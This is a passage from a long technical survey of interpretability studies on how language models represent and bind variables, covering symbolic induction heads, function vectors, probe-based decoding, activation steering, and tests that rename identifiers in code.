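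A prompt with no examples is more informative, because an unfinished line such as "ks ^ ixe ^" does not indicate any rule. Patching 16 of Gemma's 208 heads with activations from an ABA prompt raised the share of ABA answers from 1% to 56%. Patching from an ABB prompt raised the share of ABB answers from 8% to 73%. The patched prompt was the same in both cases, so the patch determined which rule the model followed. Patching only the retrieval heads produced 18% ABA answers, so those heads cannot account for the whole effect.

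### The shuffled-token test

The most direct test of content independence is to patch in the signal from a prompt with the same rule but completely different tokens. This should work as well as a patch from a prompt with the same tokens if the symbolic induction heads carry only the role, but it should not help if they carry a particular token, because that token is not the right answer in the prompt being patched.

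Wessel patched only the symbolic induction heads in this test. The last column of the table gives the improvement from a prompt with different tokens as a share of the improvement from one with the same tokens. All the prompts that received the patch had one example.

| Model and rule | Accuracy without patch | Patch from same tokens | Patch from different tokens | Share of improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
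| Llama 3.1-8B, ABA | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, ABB | 66.5% | 82.5% | 81.0% | 91% |
| Gemma 2-2B, ABA | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% | 69% |
| Gemma 2-2B, ABB | 57.0% | 84.0% | 78.0% | 78% |
| Qwen 3-4B, ABA | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% | 52% |
| Qwen 3-4B, ABB | 55.0% | 86.0% | 68.5% | 44% |

In Llama, the signal is almost entirely independent of the tokens. Some of the improvement from patching is not specific to these heads, since patching random heads also raised accuracy on the ABA rule from 59.5% to 66.5%. But when the prompt had no examples, random patches had little effect, and patching with different tokens also worked as well as patching with the same tokens.

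Wessel suggests that the heads in Gemma and Qwen carry some token-specific information in addition to the abstract rule. A patch from the same tokens could carry some direct information about the answer that a patch from different tokens would lack, so the loss may not mean that the rule itself is tied to particular tokens.

The test covers only tokens that appeared in the models' training data, and averaging over 200 prompts per rule could hide failures on a few prompts.

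### Function vectors

The role signal resembles something researchers had already found in other tasks. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) studied prompts that demonstrate a task with pairs of words, such as "hot" and "cold" for antonyms, and looked for attention heads that carry information about the task itself.

They first shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output over many correct prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The average of this increase over all tasks and prompts is the head's average indirect effect. The function vector $v_t$ for task $t$ is the sum of the average outputs $\bar a_h^{\,t}$ of the heads with the largest effects:

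$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_h^{\,t}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of selected heads. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the set contained ten heads. As with binding vectors, averaging should remove most of the information about individual words.

Adding a function vector to the residual stream can make a model perform the task without any examples. Across six tasks, this raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures include only questions the model could answer when given ten examples.

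The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence beginning 'The word "x" means', the antonym vector raised the share of continuations containing the antonym from 1.5% to 55.2%. However, *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that effective function vectors form mainly at the colon before the answer, and that they did not yet work without examples in Gemma 3.

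### How function vectors relate to symbolic induction heads

Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between each head's average indirect effect and its mediation score for symbolic induction, so the two methods pick out largely the same heads. The function vector for the ABA rule would then roughly encode "role A comes next".

By contrast, the correlation between symbolic induction scores and a standard measure of induction heads was only 0.11. The two kinds of heads may still have a common origin. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025), a study of 12 language models, found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training. It also found that learning from a few examples depends mainly on function-vector heads, especially in larger models.

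To test the connection, Wessel used 29 heads in Gemma 2-2B to compute a function vector for each rule. Wessel then added this vector to prompts with no examples and switched off the heads for one stage at a time.

| Condition | ABA accuracy | ABB accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No function vector | 1% | 11% |
| Function vector | 86% | 89% |
| Function vector, symbolic induction heads off | 65% | 89% |
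| Function vector, retrieval heads off | 13% | 29% |
| Random vector of the same length | 0% | 1% |

The function vector can replace the symbolic induction heads completely for ABB and mostly for ABA. It cannot replace the retrieval heads, which makes sense if the vector specifies a role and the model still needs to find the token that fills it.

To get these results, Wessel had to multiply the vector, which is the sum of the heads' average outputs, by 25. At its original size, it raised ABA accuracy only to 2%. The experiment shows that the later heads can use such a signal when it is strongly amplified.

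### The same task in another format

All these tests of the ABA and ABB rules change the tokens but keep the same format. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, varied the format instead. They presented each of seven relations, such as antonyms and past tenses, as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. They studied two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen2.5 models.

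Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. Vectors for different relations were very similar when the question format was the same. The format therefore influenced the vector more than the relation did.

The researchers then looked for heads whose outputs depend on the relation regardless of format. They call the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. In all four models, the five best heads for concept vectors had no overlap with the five best for function vectors, and the top 20 lists shared at most four heads.

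To compare what the two kinds of vectors do, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that mix English antonyms with translations into French. When one prompt ended with "salty", Llama-3.1-70B tended to translate the word, and gave the antonym "sweet" a probability of only 2%. The researchers then added antonym vectors taken from prompts in different formats. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points.

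| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su", +31, and "dou", +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple-choice questions | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The fragments "su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". Answers in the multiple-choice prompts begin with the bracket. So function vectors encode the format as well as the relation, while concept vectors encode mostly the relation.

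But concept vectors do not seem to cause the model to perform the task. They worked only when the prompt already contained examples of the relation. When the researchers patched heads from one format to another, the heads with the strongest effects included several function-vector heads but no concept-vector heads. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept-vector heads may detect the relation, which other heads then carry out, or may be a backup the model does not normally need.

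These results are consistent with the shuffled-token test, because a signal can be independent of the tokens but still depend on the format. Todd and colleagues had found that function vectors still work when the layout of the examples changes slightly, for instance in the punctuation between words. Switching to multiple choice is a bigger change, since the model has to output a label instead of a word.

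The two lines of research also use different tasks, so it is unclear whether the symbolic induction heads for the ABA rule would be equally sensitive to format. A successful patch within one layout does not settle this. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) makes the same general point, that an intervention can work and replicate without establishing invariance.

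### From identity rules to analogies

Identity rules require only comparing and copying. To see whether the three stages extend to harder problems, Yang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-70B on two kinds of analogies. In letter-string problems, the model has to replace a letter with the next or previous one in the alphabet, as when "i j k" becomes "i j l". In verbal problems, it has to give a synonym or an antonym.

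Patching revealed the same three stages in the same order for both kinds of problems, but the letter-string problems had another step after retrieval. The model seems to retrieve the original letter and then use multilayer perceptrons to change it into its neighbor. This step must depend on content, because the letter that follows k depends on the alphabet and not on the prompt.

The heads were also less general than the stages. The table shows the correlation between heads' scores on the two rules or relations in each task.

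| Heads | ABA and ABB | Next and previous letter | Synonyms and antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.54 | 0.57 | −0.63 |
| Retrieval | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

The negative correlation for verbal analogies means that symbolic induction heads with high scores for synonyms tended to have low scores for antonyms. The model seems to have partly separate heads for different relations, rather than one set that can represent any relation.

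Wessel also found that in Gemma 2-2B, the same two heads led the symbolic induction and retrieval stages in both identity rules and letter strings, but the symbol abstraction heads differed. The results for identity rules are therefore a good guide to the order of the stages in these analogies, but not to which heads carry out each stage or how content-independent those heads are.

None of these tasks requires a model to combine relations, as in "the opposite of the plural of the first word". Wessel describes the identity task as essentially copying from a three-column table. Success on it is weak evidence that a model can handle proofs or programs, which require combining many rules and keeping track of intermediate results.

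### Whether these are symbols

Yang and colleagues use two criteria for symbol processing. A variable must have the same representation whatever its value, and it must refer to content stored elsewhere. They argue that the three stages meet both criteria, and that neural networks can learn symbol processing without having it built in.

The criterion of reference excludes little, because every attention head can use one piece of information to find another, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

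The models meet the other criterion only approximately. The symbol abstraction heads retain some information about tokens, and in Gemma and Qwen the role signal loses part of its effect when the tokens change. In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that this retained information might explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others, even when the logic is the same.

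*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a position between the two sides of the older dispute. It reports that the representations in many networks closely resemble transformed versions of Smolensky's tensor products. On this view, symbols are part of the correct explanation of how these networks work, contrary to the view that networks make symbols unnecessary. But the networks only approximate a symbol system, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn's account would require them to implement one exactly.

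A simpler description may also fit the results for identity rules. Role A always belongs to the first item and role B to the second, so "role A" could just mean "copy the first item". Yang and colleagues found some support for this reading in patterns of four items, such as AABA and ABCB. The queries and keys of the symbolic induction heads matched an item's position within its example better than they matched the role of the item before it. The "symbol" may therefore be close to the order index that other researchers found in lists of people and objects.

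Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, report that models that process both images and text also track objects by position, using content-independent spatial indices, and that failures of these indices cause binding errors. Such an index can be useful for binding without being a symbol in Fodor and Pylyshyn's fuller sense, which requires symbols to combine into larger structures.

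A rule whose answer is not always in the same position could help distinguish the two descriptions. For example, the model might have to repeat whichever item occurs twice, giving q for "q q x", "q x q" and "x q q". A signal to copy the first item would give the wrong answer for "x q q", while a signal to copy the repeated item would work for all three.

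## Decoding studies: bindings that are present but not used

A probe can often read the right binding from a language model's activations even when the model gives the wrong answer. Pushing the activations toward the binding the probe finds sometimes corrects the answer. But a binding that is easy to read can also have no influence on the answer, because the model gets its information from somewhere else.

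### From activations to statements

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) describe probes that turn activations into statements such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos). They studied Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions, using texts about two people. Each person has a country, a favorite food and an occupation, so each text contains six facts.

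Earlier probes, such as those in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), encoded each candidate statement as a whole. With 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations, there would be 4,260 candidates. Feng and colleagues instead build statements from their parts, which takes only 131 word vectors and a way to match them:

1. One probe for each category finds the relevant words. The vector for Laos, for example, is the average activation at that word in layer 20, minus the average for all countries. The probe labels a token with the country whose vector has the highest dot product with the token's activation, or with no country if every product is below a threshold.
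2. A binding score compares each country, food or occupation with every name in the text and links it to the name with the highest score.
3. The category of the attribute supplies the relation, so a country always produces a LivesIn statement.

Because of the third step, the probes cannot distinguish living in Peru from having been born there. They also cannot output a name outside the list of 60, even if the model handles that name perfectly.

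### Finding the binding subspace

To compute the binding score, Feng and colleagues need to know which directions in the activations hold binding vectors. The earlier method of averaging over many texts gives only the differences between particular binding vectors. The new method also tests directions that do not occur in the sample texts. For "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru.", it works as follows:

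1. Move the binding vectors of the two names to their midpoint, and do the same for the countries. The model can no longer tell who lives where, so it gives the right country a probability of about 0.5.
2. Add a vector $x$ to Alice's activations and subtract it from Bob's. Add a vector $y$ to Laos's activations and subtract it from Peru's.
3. Measure $F(x,y)$, the average probability of the right country. It should rise above 0.5 only if $x$ and $y$ match as binding vectors.

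The matrix of second derivatives, $H = \nabla_x \nabla_y F(x,y)$, records how strongly each dimension of $x$ works together with each dimension of $y$. Feng and colleagues extracted the 50 strongest directions from this matrix, out of 5,120 dimensions. If $Z_s$ and $Z_t$ are the activations at two words in layer 15, the binding score is

$$d(s,t) = Z_s^{\top} U S^2 U^{\top} Z_t$$

where the columns of $U$ are the 50 directions and $S$ contains their strengths.

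Swapping two people's activations within this subspace made the model swap their countries. This worked for names and countries that had not been used to find the subspace. It also worked for a third person, although the search had used texts about only two people. The subspace therefore seems to be content-independent, at least for familiar one-token words.

The binding score partly follows the order in which names and attributes appear, as order-index experiments would suggest, but it captures more than order. In texts that continue with "the former" and "the latter", each phrase scored highest with the person it refers to, whichever phrase came first.

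### Biased and manipulated answers

Feng and colleagues built the probes from simple template sentences and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. They also manipulated the model, either by putting the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the text or by fine-tuning it to answer questions about Spanish texts incorrectly.

The table compares the probes with asking the model directly. The score is the number of statements in both the decoded list and the true list, divided by the number in either. Linking three of the six attributes to the wrong person would give 3/9, or 0.33.

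| Text | Manipulation | Asking the model | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | None | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Stories | None | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | None | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates | Instruction | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Stories | Instruction | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | Instruction | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish stories | Fine-tuning | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The instruction had almost no effect on the probes. This is not very surprising, because a model has to represent the right answer to give the opposite one. The fine-tuned model is a harder case because its weights have changed. The probes' score of 0.68 is close to what one wrong link per text would produce (5/7, or 0.71). The probes were less reliable at recovering complete lists, getting all six facts right in 55% of the ordinary stories and in only 9% of the Spanish ones after fine-tuning.

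The results for gender bias were more mixed. In these texts, a nurse might be male and a chief female, so the occupations act much like misleading names. When the text contradicted a stereotype, both the model's answers and the binding scores were less accurate, but the binding scores fell much less. Feng and colleagues conclude that the bias affects both which gender the model binds to the occupation and how it uses that binding to answer. Learned associations can thus interfere with binding as well as override a correct binding when the model answers.

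### Two characters at one position

These probes assume that each word carries the binding of one entity. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) looked for positions that carry information about several entities. They ran Qwen3-32B on 10,000 lists, each describing eight characters. Four sentences about each character implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or honesty, without naming it. They recorded the residual stream at the end of each sentence and tried to decode from it the traits of all the characters described so far.

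A trait might take a different form once the text has moved on to another character, so they used several classifiers, called slots, and let training decide when to use each. At position $t$, slot $k$ produces a vector of trait scores $z_{k,t}$. For character $e$, a routing layer gives that slot the weight $\alpha_{e,t,k}$, and the predicted probabilities are

$$p_{e,t} = \mathrm{softmax}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_{e,t,k}\, z_{k,t}\Bigr)$$

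Average accuracy across all characters and positions was 30% with one slot, 47% with two and 56% with four. Guessing would give 7%. Results for Llama-3.3-70B were similar, with 30%, 47% and 51%.

Although the slots were not assigned roles, one specialized in the character being described and another in the character before. In the text "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", the words about Bob would encode both "current character is cool" and "previous character is tall". The correlation between the two slots' weights was only 0.11, so they read from almost unrelated directions. Traits of earlier characters were harder to decode, except for those of the first character, which stayed decodable far into the list.

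### Questions that use the copy

Bogdan and Lindsey then tested whether Qwen3-32B uses the copy of Alice's information at Bob's words. For three questions, they replaced the activations at those words with activations from a text with different names or traits. For the question about opposites, they added a vector to make Bob's predecessor seem to have the opposite of Bob's trait.

| Question | Effect of changing the copy |
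|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | The answer shifts toward another name. |
| Do any neighboring characters have opposite traits? | "Yes" becomes more likely. |
| Is anyone in the list tall? | Almost none |
| What is the tall character's name? | None |

The copy suits the first question because an attention head can attend to the position whose previous character is Alice and retrieve Bob from it, much as an induction head does with tokens. For the question about opposites, the multilayer perceptrons seem to compare the two slots at Bob's words, because adding the vector to the perceptrons' inputs worked, but adding it to the keys and values that attention heads read did not.

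For the last two questions, the model relied on Alice's own words, although a probe could have found the answer at Bob's. The original information at Alice's words and the copy at Bob's conflicted in these tests, so the results do not show whether the model could use the copy if the original were missing.

### Two bindings on one word

Some sentences put two bindings on the same word:

```
Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food.
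Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks.
```

Bob prepares drinks. This is easy for a person but awkward for a transformer, because attention runs from left to right. The model has not yet reached "food" when it processes "Alice prepares", so it can first complete either binding at "food" or the punctuation after it. It has to record there that Alice prepares the food and Bob consumes it. If it records only that Alice, Bob, preparing and consuming are involved, "food" and "drinks" get identical descriptions, and the original binding problem recurs within a single position.

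Bogdan and Lindsey tested 100 variations with four questions each. Qwen3-32B did little better than guessing. Larger models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, also made frequent mistakes. A model could reach 75% accuracy without being able to do the task by storing one binding for each object, answering half the questions correctly and guessing the rest. The newest Anthropic and Google models in the test, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were the most consistently right.

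Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food." They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where the object comes first and each binding can be stored at a different name. These controls support the explanation that storing two bindings on one word causes the difficulty. The original construction is also rarer in ordinary text than either control, which may account for some of the errors.

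Outsiders cannot examine the activations of the two successful models, so they don't know how the models do it. The models might combine each person and verb into a single vector, keep the two bindings in separate slots, or store one at the object and the other at the full stop. The test required an immediate answer, but a model that can reason in writing first may avoid the problem by splitting the sentence in two.

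### Right bindings behind wrong answers

When a model gets a binding wrong, it may have failed to store the binding or failed to use it. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, tried to separate these cases in 16 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. Each of their texts randomly pairs eight nouns with eight action words, as in "lock: balance", followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one noun.

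For each model, the researchers trained probes on 200 texts, used another 200 to choose the best layer, and tested the result on a further 200. They then looked only at the texts where the model had answered wrongly. Two models made too few errors to include. For the other 14, the probe was right 32.1% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing at random among the eight action words. Its accuracy ranged from 8% in Pythia-410M to 65% in OPT-1.3B.

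A linear probe could read the right binding in some of the model's errors, but on average it failed in about two thirds of them. In those cases, the binding may be absent or stored in a form that the probe cannot read.

A probe might also have picked up which words were present or came last, instead of which word went with the noun in the question. To check, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept each list fixed and asked about all eight nouns in turn. A probe that ignored the question would give the same answer every time and be right once in eight. The actual probes beat this baseline by 37.1 points on average and did so in 15 of the 16 models. This control pools questions the models answered correctly with ones they got wrong, so it is more direct evidence for the probes in general than for their readings when the models erred.

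The researchers also used the probe to flag likely errors. Their detector treats disagreement between the probe and the model as a warning, weighted by the probe's confidence. It separated right from wrong answers better than the model's own confidence did, but not clearly better than a measure of how widely the model spread its probability over the possible answers.

The detector kept most of its advantage over the model's own confidence when the nouns and action words were new to the probe. On AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its average advantage across six models was 0.110 with new words and 0.120 with the original ones. The words were not new to the language models. The test measured only error detection, so it does not show how well the probe can name a new word's binding.

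### Steering toward the decoded binding

Ravulapalli and colleagues next used the probe to change the models' answers. Let $h$ be the residual stream at the end of the question, in the layer where they read the binding. Let $\mu_e$ be the average activation for the word that the model gave as its answer, and $\mu_{\hat c}$ the average for the word that the probe found. The edited activation is

$$h' = h + 0.5\,\|h\|\,\frac{\mu_{\hat c}-\mu_e}{\|\mu_{\hat c}-\mu_e\|}$$

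If the probe and the model agree, nothing changes. The method can be applied without knowing the right answer. In texts with six pairs and 256 tokens of code-like filler, it raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by 16.8 percentage points on average. The table shows five of these models.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors corrected | Errors corrected if steered to the right answer | Right answers kept |
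|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% | 75% | 67% | 94% | 93% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49% | 76% | 63% | 96% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 42% | 31% | 94% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% | 29% | 10% | 18% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% | 90% | 52% | 100% | 94% |

Random vectors of the same length corrected only 2% to 18% of errors, so the vector's direction matters. The method can fail for two reasons. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, steering works if the target is right, but the probe often selects the wrong target, which makes many correct answers wrong. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, even the right target rarely changes the answer, so the edited activation must have little effect on it.

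The vector in this experiment points from one action word to another. Swapping binding vectors changes which noun goes with which word, but this vector does not. The improvement shows that the probe found useful information and that the model's later layers respond to it, but not that the model had a correct binding it would normally have used in the same way.

### What a wrong answer leaves in the scores

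Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-3B texts that assign values to two keys, with 256 tokens of filler after each, and asked for the first key's value. When the model named a wrong value, a probe of the final layer still found the right one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. They conclude that the model has the information but does not route it to the output. Patching in three model families also suggests that the failure occurs late, since late attention layers tended to restore the right binding and late multilayer perceptrons tended to corrupt it.

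Their measure of the information a model uses depends only on its final choice. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give a counterexample to reading too much into such a comparison. Suppose the right answer $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the final state contains $Z$ exactly. The model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of $Z-2$:

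| Right answer | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The model always chooses 0, so a probe of the final state is right on every error. But the second score also reveals the right answer, since it is −2 in one case and −1 in the other. The model ranks the answers wrongly even though its scores contain enough information to identify the right one.

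Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether the last step in Pythia-1.4B discards the binding. They trained one decoder on the final state and another on the scores of the candidate answers. On 193 errors by the fully trained model, they found no detectable advantage for the final state, so the result doesn't support this idea. The test was weak, however, because the two decoders were right on only 14% and 18% of these errors.

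Karim and colleagues also found that repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised the number of right answers at a distance of 1,024 tokens from 0 to 399 out of 400. Repetition is a practical remedy, but it would help whether the model had lost the original binding or failed to use it, so the result does not show which occurred. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports a related failure, in which open models encode new meanings defined in a text but have trouble using them.

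### Bindings that change

Probes have been much less successful when a text later overwrites a binding. In the main experiment by Ravulapalli and colleagues, probes found the right binding on 64% of Pythia-1.4B's errors. This fell to 31%, close to that test's baseline, when a later instruction replaced the binding, and to 28% when the binding held only within a stated part of the text. Explaining the overwriting rule in the prompt did not improve the model's own answers.

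Ravulapalli and Chadha report a similar limit in texts in which objects move between boxes. Their probes found an object's original binding with 54% to 87% accuracy but its current one with at most 29%. This fits the evidence from interventions that models work out changes only when a question requires them. Tang and colleagues found no consistent record of all the boxes' contents in either Llama-3.1-70B or CodeLlama-13B.

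The result was different for Python code. When six models wrongly predicted a variable's value, a probe recovered the right value with accuracy well above the baseline. But the probe never outperformed the models' own output scores, which often ranked the right value second.

### Where probes and interventions disagree

Researchers can use probes to study errors, which many patching experiments, such as those on lookbacks, leave out. Probes can also read many facts from a story without a separate experiment for each. But the copy of Alice's trait at Bob's words shows that a probe can read a binding that the model does not use when it answers a question.

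A subspace can also work for swapping bindings but not for reading them. For comparison, Feng and colleagues used a standard method that searches directly for a subspace in which swaps change the model's answers, and found 50 dimensions that worked for swapping the first two people. Reading bindings from template sentences with the same dimensions scored 0.35, hardly better than the 0.33 from random dimensions. Their own subspace has a milder version of this problem, because it can be used to swap the second and third people but its binding scores barely distinguish them. This is probably because a swap works as long as the subspace includes the binding directions, whereas a similarity score also counts whatever else the subspace contains.

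Pythia-1.4B shows the same gap during training. After 8,000 of its 143,000 training steps, steering toward the right answer corrected 239 of 298 errors, but steering toward the probe's answer corrected only 56. By the end of training, steering toward the right answer corrected 241 of 271 errors, and steering toward the probe's answer corrected 174. Steering the activations could therefore control the answer well before the probe could reliably find the right binding in them.

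## Renaming tests and what they show about the mechanisms

Neutral names such as var0 often do little harm to a language model's performance, but misleading names cause many errors. Interventions inside models support the explanation that a word's learned meaning influences computations that should not depend on it. The evidence for other explanations comes mainly from models' behavior or from small models. Some apparent failures result from how a test grades answers.

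### Swapped Python functions

Python lets a program reassign the names of its built-in functions. Normally `len` computes a length and `print` displays something, but this program swaps them:

```
len, print = print, len
def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, tested whether models follow a binding that conflicts with ordinary usage. They took 1,000 functions from 559 GitHub repositories and added a line to each that swapped the names of two built-in functions. If the line swaps `len` and `print`, for example, the body of a function that displays the length of `x` should be `len(print(x))`, because `print` now computes the length and `len` displays it. They compared the probability a model gave to the original body, which was now wrong, with the probability it gave to a corrected body.

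Every model tested this way gave the wrong body the higher probability every time, so accuracy was 0%, compared with 50% for guessing. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family and Meta's OPT family, the larger models favored the wrong body more strongly. Models trained on code showed no clear trend. Chat models were given both versions and had to choose one. Anthropic's early Claude models chose correctly 10% to 18% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so less than 4% of the time.

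Larger models have learned more firmly that `print(len(x))` is normal code, and the test measures only the balance between this association and the swap, so their worse results do not mean that they bind names less well. The original bodies were also public, so some models may have seen them in training.

### Later models

This experiment does not seem to have been rerun on the newest models, but later studies create similar conflicts. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) gave open models the formal rules of a small programming language and asked whether a program would run or which rule it would break. One version swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that `*` meant division and `x * 0` became an error. Another replaced the operators with new symbols, such as ★ for addition.

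The models did especially badly both with swapped operators and with ★. Interference from the operators' usual meanings could explain the errors when they were swapped, but it doesn't easily explain the errors with ★, which has no usual meaning in code. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) used an earlier form of the test with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which models split into several tokens. Marinov and colleagues chose single-token symbols, so splitting does not explain their result.

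A test of stronger commercial models shows how grading can exaggerate the effect of renaming. In *ALIAS*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 to write specifications in TLA+, a language for describing how a system may behave. When they replaced the names in 111 tasks with random strings, the share of correct specifications fell from 28% to 18% for Opus and from 9% to 7% for GPT-5.

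But in 78 of the tasks, the grading program required at least one name that the task description never mentioned. A model could guess a conventional name such as TypeOK, but not its random replacement, Octvcq. Bisharat and colleagues then graded the same specifications only by the behavior they describe. The drop shrank to about 3 points for Opus and disappeared for GPT-5.

Renaming can also lower a score because the model has memorized the original task. To control for this, Bisharat and colleagues fine-tuned open models on half of the tasks and tested them on the other half. Random names still lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's score by 4.9 points and Gemma 4 31B's by 1.3 points. Unfamiliar names therefore seem to lower scores slightly by themselves, although they also take up more tokens, which made more answers hit the length limit. The effect may be different for stronger models released since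 then.

A wrong name in a model's output doesn't prove that the model bound the variable wrongly, either. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) hid misleading names in scrambled JavaScript and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to restore the code. In a physics simulation, the model kept "attraction" as the name of a repulsive force in all 12 runs that tested four different prompts, most of which told it to check the names.

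In 15 of 17 runs, however, the model's own comments described the operation correctly beside a wrong name. When Guzmán Lorenzo asked the model to write a fresh implementation instead, wrong names appeared in at most 20% of runs. Keeping the names is defensible when restoring someone's code, so the result is better evidence of how the model understood the task than of how well it understood the program. The study is small, and Guzmán Lorenzo scored the comments knowing which names were wrong.

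### Neutral and misleading names

Comparing neutral names with misleading ones helps separate the effect of losing a clue from the effect of a false one. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) showed models a piece of code and two descriptions, one of that code and one of an unrelated program. They then replaced the names in the code with either placeholders, such as func0 and var0, or names from the unrelated program. The table shows how often each model chose the right description.

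| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Neutral names made almost no difference to three of the four models. Misleading names biased all four toward the program the names came from, although the code still did the same thing.

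Names had less effect when a few lines of code were enough to determine the answer. In another test, Shen and colleagues asked for the type of a variable, such as a number or a list, in 317 cases where the surrounding code made the type clear. Renaming the variable changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

Warning models about altered names, or showing them examples, narrowed the gap in summarizing code but did not close it. Training smaller models on code with neutral names also helped them handle misleading names, but lowered their performance on normal code. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the experiments measured only behavior.

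In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) asked models to predict the output of 20 short functions in Python and JavaScript. The task does not require knowing what the names in the code mean. They compared the models with 50 computer science students from an earlier study.

| | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
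| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.6% | 23.4% | 12.4% |
| All students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| Most experienced students | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% |

The two strongest models lost at most one point with neutral names but 11 to 12 points with misleading ones, although both reason in writing before they answer. For the DeepSeek model, most of the loss was in JavaScript. The most experienced students did better with misleading names, perhaps because they traced the code more carefully, but this group was small.

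Misleading names did not consistently make the models more confident in their mistakes. Across a larger set of 50 problems, average confidence in wrong answers was lower with misleading names than with neutral ones on 26 and higher on 24.

### A circuit for syllogisms

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, looked inside a model for a content-independent mechanism and then tested whether content disturbs it. They gave GPT-2 Medium, a model from 2019 with 345 million parameters, unfinished syllogisms such as this one:

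```
All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are
```

The letters varied from text to text. The model succeeded if it gave C, the right answer, a higher score than B, the term the two premises share. It did so 67% of the time.

To locate the heads that use the shared term, Kim and colleagues changed the second B to another letter, which breaks the link between the premises. They then patched in activations from the intact text. In a separate experiment, they changed all the letters to find the heads that carry the terms themselves. The results suggest that the model works in four steps:

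1. Heads at the end of the text find the earlier "A are" and copy the token after it, which is B. This is a longer version of what an induction head does, and here it gives the wrong answer.
2. At the second B, induction heads detect that B has occurred before.
3. Head 11.10 carries this information from the second B to the position of C, where it writes a signal that lowers the score of B.
4. Later heads copy the information at C to the end of the text. C gains and B loses, which can reverse the result of step 1.

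Head 11.10 seems to treat all letters alike. Kim and colleagues used its weights to calculate how attending to each of the 26 capital letters changes the scores of all 26. The result had a clear diagonal pattern, in which attending to a letter lowers that letter's score.

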